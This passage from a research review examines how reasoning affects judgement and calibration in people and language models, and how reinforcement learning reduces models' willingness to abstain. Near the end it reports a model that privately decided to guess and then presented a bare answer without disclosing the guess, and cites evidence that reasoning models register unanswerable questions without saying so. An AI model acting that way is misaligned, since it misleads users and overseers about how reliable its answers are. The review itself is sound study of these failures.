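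Newell and Shanks also review a bolder claim, that people choose better when distracted from a decision than when they think about it. In one experiment, participants read 40 facts about four fictional cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, against 25% of those who deliberated. Many laboratories could not reproduce the effect. In a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. These results are strong evidence against the idea that unconscious thought leads to better decisions. They have less bearing on the jam and poster studies, which tested the effect of having to put reasons into words.

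The best evidence on that question from outside Wilson's group comes from *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000). People who reasoned explicitly before deciding made worse judgements on an intuitive task and better ones on an analytic task. The jam and poster studies had 49 and 43 participants, so the size of any harm is uncertain, but a harm that depends on the task is more plausible than a general one.

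### Describing a face before recognising it

Far larger experiments have tested a related effect, *verbal overshadowing*, in which describing something makes it harder to recognise. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported it in 1990. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery, then either described the robber or listed American states and their capitals. Those who described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

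In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using a shared plan fixed in advance. Participants wrote for five minutes, worked on a crossword for 20, and looked at eight faces. The first plan accidentally reversed two stages of the main original experiment, and the organisers decided to run both orders.

| Order after the video | Laboratories | Effect of describing on correct identification | 95% interval |
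|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is therefore real, and it was about four times as large when the description came directly before the choice, which is where a reflection step normally comes. The experiment can't show whether the harm came from describing the face late or from choosing soon afterwards, because changing the order changed both.

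Alogna and colleagues also compared the two errors participants could make: picking an innocent person or saying that the robber was not there. Among those who erred, participants who had written a description were less likely to pick an innocent person, by 12 points in the first order and 15 in the second. They may have remembered the face less well, or they may have become more reluctant to pick anyone. The robber was in every line-up, so "not present" was always wrong and caution could only lower accuracy. If some line-ups had left him out, the same caution might have prevented false accusations. A test of a reflection step can mislead in the same way if every question has an answer, because an agent that has become more willing to abstain will only look less accurate.

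### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists often ask people to think aloud, a method that wouldn't work if speaking always disturbed people's thoughts. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently, covering nearly 3,500 participants. People who said whatever passed through their minds performed as well as silent ones (a correlation of −0.03 between speaking and performance). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better on average. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

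It is therefore the request to explain that changes people's thinking, because they have to find information that the choice itself may not have needed. On many tasks they find something useful, such as a rule or an overlooked step, but with jams and posters they found features that mattered little. Explaining helped on average in the meta-analysis, which is a good reason not to read the jam study as a warning against explanation in general.

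The distinction between thinking aloud and explaining does not fully apply to language models. A person thinking aloud voices thoughts they would have had anyway, but a model's written reasoning feeds into its answer. Even an open-ended chain of thought can therefore change what the model concludes, as asking for an explanation does with people.

### Models on tasks where thinking harms people

In *Mind Your Step* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether reasoning hurts models on tasks where psychologists had reported that deliberation makes people worse. They adapted six such tasks for models and compared answers with and without written reasoning.

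On three of the tasks, models did worse when they reasoned first, as people do. In one, the model saw strings of letters generated by hidden rules, then judged whether new strings obeyed the same rules. People can often do this by feel and do worse when they try to work out the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. The two models were trained separately, so the gap reflects more than the reasoning, but GPT-4o also did worse when prompted to reason.

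The second task was to recognise a face, and written reasoning again lowered accuracy. In the third, the model learned labels for a list of items over repeated rounds with feedback. A simple rule predicted most but not all of the labels. People who explain the labels to themselves tend to look for a general rule and hold on to it despite the exceptions. Models needed more rounds to learn the list when they wrote out their reasoning, even though they could have learned each item separately.

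Results were mixed on the other three tasks, in which models had to notice whether statements contradicted each other, answer a spatial question about tilted glasses of water, and choose the best apartment from a long set of features. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning harms a model when people's difficulty comes from the task itself, but may not when it comes from a limit that only people have. A person deliberating about apartments has to remember the features, whereas a model can reread them in its prompt. Another possible explanation for the apartment result is that deliberation doesn't harm people's choices there. That task comes from the same research on distraction as the fictional cars, where later experiments found no harm from deliberation in people.

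These results come from 2024 models. They are still useful for choosing particular tasks to test on newer models, but the size of the losses is weak evidence of how much a current model would lose.

### Larger reasoning budgets and irrelevant details

More recently, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning removes the influence of details that should not matter. The tests used seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 30 management decisions. Each decision had a plain version and a version with a detail added to trigger one of six known human biases. For anchoring, the detail was an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. For framing, it was a description of the choice in terms of gains or losses.

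The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options, ten times for each version. The bias score was

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T is the average answer with the added detail, μ_C the average answer without it, n the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Anchoring had an average score of 0.163, which is a shift of about 1.6 steps on the 11-point scale.

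Reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. The reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger in absolute value than those of their non-reasoning counterparts (interval −0.010 to 0.074), and no model's scores reliably shrank as it wrote more. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly shifted answers in the same direction as in humans. Framing reliably shifted them in the opposite direction, and loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias also tended in the opposite direction in all seven models.

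Some of these reversed shifts may be sensible. Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who maximised expected value would produce the reversal on the loss-aversion items. If the models were doing this, the overall average counts some good judgement as bias, and anchoring is the clearer test of whether reasoning helps.

The amount of reasoning also varied much less than the requested limits. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, because the service that relayed the requests converted all three into one effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model often went over the lowest limit and wrote about as much at the highest setting as at the middle one. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. It also gives designers a reason to log how many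 reasoning tokens an agent uses, since changing the setting may not change how much the agent reasons.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items that tested it, but by an average of only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and the result just missed statistical significance. The instruction is easy to try, but leaving the irrelevant number out of the prompt, where possible, avoids the problem.

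Skipping the reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments by giving a single letter, without written reasoning. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected any that was plainly worse than another. But changing an option's place in the list, or adding a third option that was worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

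The mathematics of how a model picks its next token explains when this matters. If the model's internal scores for answers A and B are u_A and u_B, then

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose, as an illustration, that τ is 1 and that being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score. If A is otherwise ahead by 3, the model picks A 97% of the time when A comes first and 92% when it comes second. If A is ahead by only 0.2, it picks A 67% of the time in one order and 43% in the other, so the order decides which option usually wins. Buchanan and Foster likewise found that the instability shows only when a model is close to indifferent. An agent that compares two similar drafts should judge them in both orders, and report a near tie if the verdict changes. Their experiment leaves open whether written reasoning would weaken the effect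 of position.

### Tasks that call for caution

Asking for reasons is riskiest when the relevant features are hard to put into words, as when judging the tone of a message, the look of a page, or whether two photographs show the same person. The evidence from people is strong for faces and much weaker for preferences. An agent asked for reasons before choosing between two page designs may write about the number of buttons, because buttons are easy to count, and then base its choice on that number.

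Caution about asking for reasons first also makes sense when an agent has to learn from examples that include exceptions. Suppose it flags invoices by comparing them with past decisions, which mostly follow a price limit but with exceptions for certain suppliers. Asking it to explain each decision first may lead it to state the price limit as the rule and apply it to every supplier. The experiments give no comparable reason for caution when someone can write down the grounds for an answer and check them, as in arithmetic or contract terms.

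If a designer is unsure whether asking for reasons first will harm the judgement, they can compare three versions of the agent: one that only answers, one that answers and then gives reasons, and one that gives reasons first. Reasons written after the answer can't affect it, so the second version gives the user an explanation without risking the judgement, though the explanation may be a rationalization. If the task is a matter of taste and has no answer key, the designer can borrow a measure from the poster study and check a few weeks later whether users kept or replaced what the agent chose for them.

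## Letting a model reason longer before it states its confidence

People often become surer of an answer when they have more time to think about it, even if the answer gets no better. Two experiments found this with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An example of a syllogism is "All florists are shopkeepers. Some shopkeepers are rich. So some florists are rich." The conclusion is easy to believe but doesn't follow, because the rich shopkeepers might all be jewellers. For each problem, participants judged whether the conclusion followed and gave their confidence, first quickly and then again after more thought.

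The participants' confidence rose with the extra time, but their accuracy hardly changed. They were also more confident about conclusions that were plainly believable or plainly unbelievable than about neutral ones, though they did no better on believable problems than on neutral ones. Confidence had little or no correlation with accuracy. The psychologists concluded that people decide quickly, using cues such as believability, and then use the extra time to justify the decision.

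A model that behaved like this would become more overconfident the longer it reasoned. But reasoning often makes models more accurate, and it didn't make these participants more accurate. Experiments on models have found both better and worse calibration, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

### Long reasoning compared with little or none

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. They instructed both kinds of model to work step by step, so the comparison is mostly between long and short reasoning.

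On two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which ask plain factual questions, the paired models were about equally accurate. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% of the questions right and its counterpart Qwen2.5 got 71.8%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of about 85% or 95%, while the reasoning model used a wider range. In another pair, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate on NonambigQA than the ordinary version, yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the better calibration in these cases.

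LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death, gave a similar result. Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups guessed almost equally well. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. This is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because some of the chat models were much smaller, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

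To see when the improvement happens, Yoon's group cut off each model's reasoning at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. For one question, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the right answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, at every cut. Its confidence rose after it wrote that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Across the two factual sets, the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the reasoning went on. The non-reasoning models' calibration did not improve consistently, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

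### Which part of the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to see which ones mattered. In one version, GPT-4.1 cut the phrases that express doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it cut the alternatives that R1-Distill-Qwen had explored and the steps it had taken back, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In a third, the researchers cut the passage where R1-Distill-Qwen assessed its own confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen then read what remained and gave an answer and a confidence level.

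| Reasoning the model read | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

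Accuracy barely changed between the edited versions. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most, leaving expected calibration error about as high as with no reasoning. Reasoning that only builds a case for one answer resembles how the psychologists thought people approached syllogisms.

The passage on confidence made little difference, which suggests that prompting a model to consider other answers may help more than prompting it to consider how sure it is. Removing the phrases of doubt made the model more overconfident, but on TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right, unlike those at 65%. An engineer who can correct the confidence scores afterwards might do slightly better with this version.

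The editing also shortened the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of removing alternatives from the effect of reducing length. But length alone doesn't seem to be enough, because calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of finished reasoning to make the model continue. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity.

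Models without special training can also benefit from long, exploratory reasoning. The researchers showed three such models examples of it and asked them to reason the same way, and all three became better calibrated on both factual sets. GLM-4 improved most. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Training has separate effects on whether models admit ignorance.

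Long reasoning also improves calibration when a task has many right answers and the model has to find them all. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list every course timetable that meets a set of constraints, or every group of numbers that adds up to a target. The models then gave their confidence in the list, and the researchers compared that confidence with the share of valid solutions they had found. With short reasoning, models found few solutions but were very confident, and every ECE was above 0.78. Long reasoning lowered the ECE in all three model families. The ECE fell below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the openly available models.

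In this experiment, Guan and colleagues stopped the reasoning after different numbers of reflection rounds. Models that had gone through more rounds had found more solutions and were less sure that their list was complete. Each new solution probably lowered the model's confidence because it was direct evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, whereas a model trying to remember a date gets no such evidence.

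### When ECE improves only because accuracy does

If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Its confidence is still no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer.

For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy. Therefore

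change in ECE = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

A larger reasoning budget lowers an overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) when it raises accuracy more than confidence. If accuracy stays the same, any rise in confidence increases ECE.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) of four reasoning models on five benchmarks. The correlation between the two was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and close to −1 for the other three models, which looked well calibrated on questions that were easy for them and badly calibrated on hard ones. A well-calibrated model would show almost no correlation.

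They also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy rose by 10.8 points from the low to the high budget, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals their average confidence minus their accuracy, so their average confidence also rose by about five points. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

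The result was the opposite on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where a larger budget raised accuracy a little and ECE by much more. SimpleQA is an unusually hard test, because its makers kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither measure changed much.

Averaged over all the benchmarks, a larger reasoning budget improved both accuracy and calibration. Mei and colleagues write in their abstract, though, that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". This was true on SimpleQA and on the questions that a model got wrong at every budget. On the questions that were always answered wrong, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so the models had become surer of their mistakes. Mei and colleagues compare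 this with the syllogism experiments, where people also grew more confident with time.

Even when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, its confidence can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones if confidence in the right answers rises by more. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures this separation, so their results can't settle whether it improved. The models also broke the required answer format more often at higher budgets, especially on GPQA, so the comparison between budgets doesn't cover exactly the same answers.

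### Finer steps in the budget

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget more finely but measured something different. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, labels many statements in its reports with how sure its scientists are, such as "high confidence". The researchers removed these labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess which of four levels the scientists had chosen.

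Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without reasoning and reached 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On a second task, guessing how a cancer research agency had classified possible causes of cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% at the maximum.

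The model's ratings of the climate statements also went from 6% too high without reasoning to 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. On the cancer task, they went from 15.6% too high to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Both budgets are tiny compared with the maximum, so these figures are clearer evidence of harm from short reasoning than from very long reasoning. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure on the climate task has a margin of error of five or six points, so the early gain could be chance, though the later drop to 35.7% is less likely to be.

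Overconfidence here means rating a scientific claim as more certain than the scientists did. The model never gave a probability that its own guess was right. A model that guessed "very high" for a claim labelled "medium", but gave that guess only a 40% chance of being right, could be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The study therefore applies to agents that judge the strength of evidence, and only indirectly to agents that judge their own answers.

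### Newer models and numerical estimates

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models estimated 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. With each estimate, they gave a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The researchers ran nine reasoning models at low, medium and high effort where those settings were available.

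The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort. Models appropriately gave wider ranges at higher effort, but across the reasoning models, the share containing the true value did not change significantly. The choice of model mattered far more than effort, with Claude Opus 4.5's ranges containing the true value 42.6% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5%.

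More reasoning effort made some models' estimates more accurate. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, then changed little at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's error stayed at about 23% at every effort level.

Unanswered questions made other comparisons misleading. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort. It looked more accurate at low effort, probably because it had skipped harder questions. DeepSeek's model failed on 89% of questions at low effort because it used up its budget before reaching an answer. Designers who compare effort settings should therefore count unanswered questions and compare accuracy only on the questions answered at both settings.

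A simple statistical correction brought most groups close to the 95% target, which extra effort had not done. For some of the questions, Hobor and colleagues divided the error in each estimate by the width of the stated range. They then found the ratio that would cover about 95% of those errors and used it to widen the ranges for the remaining questions. If the ratio were 3, for example, an estimate of 20% with a 4-point range of 18% to 22% would get a new range extending 12 points in each direction, from 8% to 32%. Like Platt scaling, the method needs past questions with known answers, and it doesn't improve the estimates themselves.

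### When the model lacks a fact

Reasoning can help a model work out an answer from what it already knows. It can also help the model recall facts, which may be why some models do better on factual questions when they reason. But it can't supply a fact the model never learned. This could explain why larger reasoning budgets improved calibration on GPQA and worsened it on SimpleQA. A science problem often has steps the model can work through and check, but a model that doesn't know what year an artist received a commission can only make more or less plausible guesses.

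The explanation fits the results, but Mei and colleagues didn't test it directly, and GPQA and SimpleQA also differ in difficulty, format and how their questions were chosen. Yoon's group found that reasoning improved calibration on two sets of factual questions, so the explanation can't be that reasoning never helps with them. But their models got between 45% and 82% of those questions right, while Mei's got less than 40% of SimpleQA right. Perhaps long reasoning helps a model detect that its recall is unreliable when it has learned something about the subject, but only adds detail to a guess when it has learned nothing. Nobody has tested this by varying how much a model has learned while keeping the type of question fixed.

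Web search gives a model new information, and Lacombe and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the climate statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly by reasoning alone and 89.3% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. The researchers conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning.

The comparison probably exaggerates how well models use evidence. The labels appear right beside the statements in the IPCC reports, and the paper describes no measure to keep those reports out of the search results. A model that finds the original sentence can copy the label without weighing any evidence. This doesn't matter for an agent whose job is to look up published facts, but it makes the comparison much less informative about questions whose answers nobody has published.

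Hobor and colleagues tested search on questions closer to that second kind. They calculated their statistics from raw data, and the exact figures did not appear in published sources. In a preliminary test, search worsened the estimates more often than it improved them. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the group without search, but on so few questions that the gain could be chance. The researchers suggest that search disrupts a model that already knows a subject well. Before replacing a larger reasoning budget with search, a designer should check that the search can find the answer itself, not just pages on the same topic.

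### Forecasts and a scoring problem

Forecasting is a natural test of whether reasoning improves calibration, because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Five models answered 300 questions about events that were decided after their training data ended. Nel concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which had the worst ECE when run at its highest effort setting.

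The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it compares different models rather than the same model at two effort settings. The ECE figures also seem to be wrong for most of the models. Each model was prompted to answer yes or no and then give the probability that the answer was "yes". A model that answered "no" should have given a probability below 50%, but most of the models often gave one above 50%.

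| Model | Questions answered "yes" | Questions where the stated number was above 50% | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 69 | 299 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. It was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". The scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes", so a correct, confident "no" counted as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.5, the only model whose numbers mostly agreed with its answers, also had the lowest ECE.

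Other figures in the paper don't have this problem. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1%, but 65.3% of its answers were right, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. Qwen3 was overconfident by 16 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by between four and five. The models were therefore overconfident about the future, but GPT-5.2 does not stand out, and the results don't show whether its long reasoning helped or hurt.

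Designers can easily make the same mistake in their own tests. It is safer to ask for the probability that the agent's answer is right. If the test needs the probability of "yes", the designer should count how often the stated probability contradicts the answer before calculating scores.

### Do models lock in an early answer?

Several researchers have suggested that models become overconfident after long reasoning because they settle on an answer early and spend the rest of their reasoning supporting it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes this mathematically as hypothesis lock-in. In this account, the first few tokens of the reasoning commit the model to a hypothesis, which makes text that agrees with the hypothesis more likely. The model ends up with a long, consistent argument and reports high confidence because of that consistency.

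Suppose the first hypothesis is wrong on a share ε of the questions and the model never changes it. Accuracy then stays at 1 − ε however long the model reasons, and overconfidence with a reasoning budget B is

overconfidence(B) = average confidence(B) − (1 − ε)

If 30% of first hypotheses are wrong and average confidence rises from 75% to 90%, overconfidence rises from 5 points to 20. This result follows from assuming that the first answer never changes and that confidence grows with the length of the argument. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave this way.

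Hiremath and Hiremath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 47 trick questions. They asked it for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or a full exploration with several approaches. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, so the model was not stuck with its first answers. Overconfidence fell from 49 points to about 25. Lock-in predicts the opposite for long reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that real models can revise their first hypothesis.

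Their main evidence for drift is that ECE was worst with two or three sentences of reasoning (0.104) and best with the most (0.015). But ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy on the same answers, and both values are far below the reported gaps of 25 points or more, so some of the figures must be wrong or come from different sets of answers. Also, only 42% of the responses were usable. The experiment neither confirms nor rules out lock-in.

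Other explanations of this kind are also conjecture. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may become circular, and Nel that it may reinforce the model's first guess, but neither tested the suggestion. Guan and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-8B as it worked on tasks with many solutions. When the model reasoned briefly, its middle layers concentrated their attention on fewer parts of the earlier text. They interpret this as the model narrowing its search too soon, but describe the evidence as preliminary. It comes from one small model, and narrow attention may accompany overconfidence without causing it.

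Yoon and colleagues came closest to testing the lock-in account when they removed the alternative answers from a model's reasoning. They found that a one-sided argument leaves a model more overconfident than an argument that considers other answers. This supports part of the account, but it doesn't show that reasoning becomes more one-sided as it gets longer. In the models they tested, calibration mostly kept improving until the reasoning reached its natural end.

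### Setting the reasoning budget

Designers have fairly good grounds for letting a model do some reasoning before it states its confidence, at least when it explores alternatives as it reasons. The case for raising the reasoning budget further is weaker and depends on the task. It is strongest when the model can calculate, check or enumerate, as in planning a timetable, because more reasoning can correct the answer or reveal that it is incomplete. For a question about an obscure fact, more reasoning may only make the model more confident in a guess.

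Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, and the size of the effects may have changed. A designer can check by running the usual comparison at two or three effort settings and also recording average confidence in wrong answers. If confidence in wrong answers rises with effort while accuracy and AUROC stay level, the lower setting is better. It also helps to read some of the reasoning at each setting and count how often the model considers a second answer. Longer reasoning is unlikely to improve the agent's confidence if it doesn't consider more alternatives.

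## How training to reason affects admitting ignorance

Most reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, learn largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right, whether through sound reasoning or a lucky guess, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts that scored above average.

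### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right earns p on average by answering, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above 0, even if it is only 2%. If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem end in "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, training makes the guess more likely and the other seven responses less likely.

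If the model also states its confidence, it gets the same reward whether it says 5% or 99%. The reward doesn't directly encourage the model to state higher confidence, but it doesn't encourage accurate confidence either.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model trained this way working on a geometry problem. In its reasoning, the model tries a few ideas, mentions the time constraints and writes "I'll guess 1". Its final answer gives only a number, without mentioning that it guessed.

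### What happens to "I don't know"

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models declined to answer questions from two factual datasets. It compared ordinary chat models with models trained to imitate long reasoning written by a version of DeepSeek-R1, and with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Models | Chat model | After imitating long reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
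|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

Most of the extra answers were wrong. On questions that the chat model had declined, the smaller reasoning models were right only 2% to 4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 11%.

In the Qwen models, nearly all of the drop came before reinforcement learning, so the guessing incentive can't have caused it directly. The models may have copied the habit of guessing from DeepSeek-R1, which learned under that incentive. They also started from a base model without chat training, so they may never have learned to decline to answer.

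Stated confidence sometimes became better calibrated even as models answered more often. On AIME mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.752 to 0.240 after imitation and to 0.183 after reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA's factual questions, it rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after imitation, then fell to 0.624 after reinforcement learning. These scores cover only the questions the model attempted. Zeng and colleagues also cite a contrasting earlier comparison, in which OpenAI's o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

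*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that nobody could answer as asked. In one example, a person says a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets, including mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed necessary information.

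When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the chat models they were made from. Comparing each model with its own starting point avoids the problem in the Qwen comparison. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the models sometimes invented the missing information.

The most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that such training could cut refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%.

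The models may notice a problem without reporting it. Kirichenko's group found that the models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. This doesn't prove that the models knew a question was unanswerable, because counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions also produced more false alarms on answerable questions. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable and fail to say so. If that is right, the models are failing at honesty as well as knowledge.

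### Why the answer's probability stops being informative

Some systems measure a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its answer token, such as "A" or "Safe", rather than by asking the model. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested how training affects this probability. They trained small Qwen3 models either by reinforcement learning, with reasoning before the answer, or by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, without reasoning.

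On a set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had these results:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |

The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the training failed to correct overconfidence, not that it caused the problem. The two trained versions also differed in whether they reasoned, so the gap between them isn't due to the reward alone.

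To find out why reinforcement learning didn't help, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question before any extra training. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the model assigned the answer token a probability above 0.99. Training therefore had almost no responses with lower certainty to reinforce.

The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The model was copying the conclusion of the reasoning, so the answer token's probability showed how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer, but was a poor guide to whether the reasoning was right.

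Yaldiz and colleagues propose training the answer token separately, towards certainty when the answer is right and towards equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.148 to 0.106, but also reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The experiments cover only small models and this one kind of confidence, but they are a good reason to test an answer token's probability before using it as a confidence score after a reflection step.

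### What newer models show

Some current models admit ignorance far more readily than earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. On the first version, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version is harder for most models, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54.

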